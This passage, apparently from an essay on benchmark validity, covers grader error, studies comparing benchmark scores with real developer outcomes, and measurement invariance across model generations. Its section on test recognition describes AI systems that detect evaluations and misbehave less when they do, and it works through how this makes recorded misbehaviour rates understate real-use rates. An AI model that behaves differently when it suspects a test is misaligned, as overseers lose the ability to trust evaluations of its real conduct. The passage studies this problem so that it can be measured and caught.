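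Rankings are not enough to check a correction for grader error. Correcting every system with the same grader error rates changes the scores but not their order or their correlation with any outcome, so the correction can improve only predictions of the actual rate.

Repairing a benchmark's questions can change how it ranks models. Gevers and Daelemans tested whether it also makes the benchmark better at predicting performance on other tasks. They compared four common-sense benchmarks with reworked versions, using 23 models and eight other tasks that need similar reasoning. The reworked versions were not reliably better predictors. The clearest difference favored the original WinoGrande, which had a rank correlation of 0.88 with a task about people's false beliefs, against 0.35 for its paraphrased version. But the eight tasks were themselves short tests, one with only 31 items, so this is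 at most indirect evidence about real use.

METR's study of software maintainers comes closer to real use. Across five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate, after a correction, was on average 24 points below the SWE-bench Verified score. The maintainers approved only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Without that correction, the gap was 35 points. Results from real use also have a response, and an evaluator who treats them as exact will attribute some of their noise to the benchmark. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer normally would.

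*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses a natural experiment. In June 2026 a US export control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these developers and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of code changes merged within a week by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

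Hua's estimate of 1.4 points is much smaller than the benchmark's 10.8-point gap, partly because these developers already merged about 93% of their changes before the release of Fable 5, which left little room to improve. Fable 5 fails about a third fewer benchmark tasks than Opus 4.8 (20% versus 31%). The same reduction in unmerged changes would have raised the merge rate by 2.5 points if the developers had used Fable 5 for everything. They named it in 82% of their changes before the suspension and in 27% afterwards, which lowers the expected gain to about 1.4 points. The exact match with Hua's estimate is luck, because the estimate's interval is wide, but the result doesn't contradict the benchmark.

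Hua's second analysis is harder to explain this way. Across five upgrades to higher-scoring models, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Those developers had merged about 94.5% of their changes, so a quarter fewer failures should have added about 1.4 points. The number of changes merged per week, which has no ceiling, rose by 2.4%, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%. The developers chose when to switch models. In a sample from the first analysis, authors merged 95% of the changes themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. Hua attributes the result to people mainly giving AI systems tasks that the older models could already do.

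A benchmark can predict one aspect of use and miss another. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ranked 11 AI tools that comment on proposed code changes. One ranking used developers' reactions to the comments in real projects, and the other used a test on 50 changes whose problems experts had listed. The rankings agreed fairly well on precision, the share of a tool's comments that were useful (rank correlation 0.69, interval 0.12 to 0.94), but not on a combined score that also counts missed problems. Experts list every problem they find, including some that don't matter enough to developers at the time for them to fix.

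More encouragingly, *CivWorldBench* (2026) found correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 between models' scores from simulated worlds and their performance at forecasting real events. Each comparison had only four to six models, though, and with four models a correlation has to reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Pooling the comparisons gave a significant correlation of 0.73.

The closest thing to a full bottom-line test concerns misbehaviour rather than capability. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies as forecasts for the new model. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. Among 13 cases in which a rate changed by at least half, their method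 predicted the direction correctly in 12, compared with 7 for a conventional set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and one rate was 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues also traced the errors to their sources. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations and compared the results with what it had actually done, which amounts to a closure test on real data. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that worked differently, and less from changes in what people asked. In forward-folding terms, errors in the response mattered more than errors in the distribution it was applied to.

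### Comparing the response across generations

The response can pass all of these checks for today's systems and still fail them for next year's. Koch's requirement that the response stay the same for every theory is harder to meet with benchmarks, because new systems write different kinds of answers and may have trained on the test questions.

Psychologists call the corresponding requirement *measurement invariance*. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition,

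F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where X is the score, ξ the ability and g the group. Test-takers of equal ability must have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. When a single question breaks this rule, psychologists speak of *differential item functioning*.

To look for it, an evaluator compares old and new systems of similar ability, since new systems may pass more often simply because they are better. Suppose 40 older and 40 newer systems have about the same score on the rest of the benchmark, and 20 of the older ones pass a certain task but 32 of the newer ones do. The odds of passing are 1 for the older group and 4 for the newer one. On the ability scale, with a discrimination of 1, the task has become about 1.4 units easier for new systems than their ability explains. The p-value is about 0.006, but about one task in a benchmark of 200 would show such a difference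 by chance, so the evaluator should check the result on other systems. Few benchmarks have results from 80 comparable systems, and repeated attempts by the same system are no substitute.

Matching works only if most of the benchmark's tasks still measure ability in the same way. If leaked answers make every task easier by the same amount, the new systems will look more able and no single task will stand out. Dhar and colleagues faced this problem when they compared languages. Because a model's overall performance depends on the language, they had no clean way to match abilities, so they compared the order of the questions instead. An evaluator who compares generations can add newly written tasks. If new systems gain ten points on the old tasks but only three on new ones of similar difficulty, about seven points of the gain on the old tasks probably come from a change in the response.

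Grader error rates are easier to compare, because people can check answers from each generation. METR's reviews suggest that the errors do change. Many more code changes passed the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more that passed without properly fixing the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, poor code quality became a more common reason for rejection. The samples are small, with 30 to 63 passing changes per model, so each acceptance rate has a standard error of roughly six to nine percentage points. An evaluator would need about 200 wrong answers from each generation to have an 80% chance of noticing that a grader now passes 20% of wrong answers instead of 10%.

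The grader may also change, for example when a company updates the model that does the judging. Regrading a fixed set of old answers from time to time will show this, but it won't show whether the grader mishandles a new kind of answer, so the human checks have to continue. Cole recommends monitoring the cutoffs between grades for drift and examining the answers when a change is unexplained, since real improvement can also shift the cutoffs.

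The timing of a change can help identify its source. Zhang and colleagues found eight abrupt shifts in the daily scores of six code-review tools. The tools shifted at different times, whereas a change in the AI judge they shared should have affected them all at once. Five of the shifts matched the makers' public release notes. The team also ran its fixed test before and after five of the shifts, and each time the test score moved in the same direction as the daily score.

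### When a system recognises the test

AI systems can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and they may then behave differently. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expresses awareness of being evaluated significantly more often than the company's earlier models. According to OpenAI, such awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests. Williams and colleagues found that models identified conventional evaluations as tests far more often than they mistook real conversations for tests, and that the rates for simulated conversations were close to those for real ones.

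Nothing like this happens in a calorimeter. An electron from a test beam and an electron from a collision leave the same kind of signal if they have the same energy and direction, so physicists can calibrate with one and measure the other. A system that recognises tests breaks this separation, because the instrument now affects the behaviour it is supposed to record. If the system recognises a share w of the tests, and shows some behaviour at rate r₁ when it recognises a test and r₀ when it doesn't, the recorded rate is

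w r₁ + (1 − w) r₀.

A system might misbehave in 1% of the tests it recognises and in 5% of other cases. If it recognises 60% of tests, the evaluator records a rate of 2.6%. In real use, where it suspects a test only 2% of the time, the rate is 4.9%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 90% of tests, the recorded rate falls to 1.4%. This looks like a large improvement, but behaviour in real use is unchanged. Recognising a test can also raise or lower ability scores, depending on whether the system takes more care or makes less effort.

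Koch's remedy is to give a hidden influence its own true bins, which here would separate attempts where the system recognised the test from those where it didn't. But the evaluator can't sort the attempts reliably, because a system may recognise a test without saying so. The share w also changes with each system and each test, so the evaluator can't measure it once and reuse the value. Running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test gives some information, but only about the signs the evaluator thought of.

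Tests built from real requests contain fewer such signs, and the evaluator can apply the same graders to real use after release. Williams and colleagues did both, but their data left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files. A sample of ordinary conversations may also contain few of the rare situations that matter most for safety.

### Failures and what reveals them

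The last five failures in this table can pass every check on the recorded results. Evaluators need new evidence to find them.

| Failure | How it looks | What reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake in the fitting program | The fit misses a known answer | Closure test |
| Uncertainty left out | Intervals are too narrow | Closure test with new calibration samples |
| Family that doesn't match the counts | Too many or too few tasks at some pass counts | Simulated test of fit |
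| Stored replies counted as new attempts | Every task passes always or never | Fresh attempts |
| Fit that works only for familiar tasks | Good fit, poor predictions elsewhere | Held-out groups of tasks |
| A few tasks that have become easier for new systems | Unusually high pass rates at equal ability | Comparison of matched systems |
| Family that is wrong beyond the data | Good fit, wrong forecast for many attempts | Many more attempts at unsolved tasks |
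| Quality that changes without crossing the pass mark | Identical passes and failures | A finer grading scale |
| Leaked answers or a flattering style that raises all results | Looks like real improvement | Newly written tasks; answers checked by people |
| Kind of task missing from the benchmark | No trace in the results | Tasks of that kind |
| Different behaviour in recognised tests | Steady or improving results | Records from real use |
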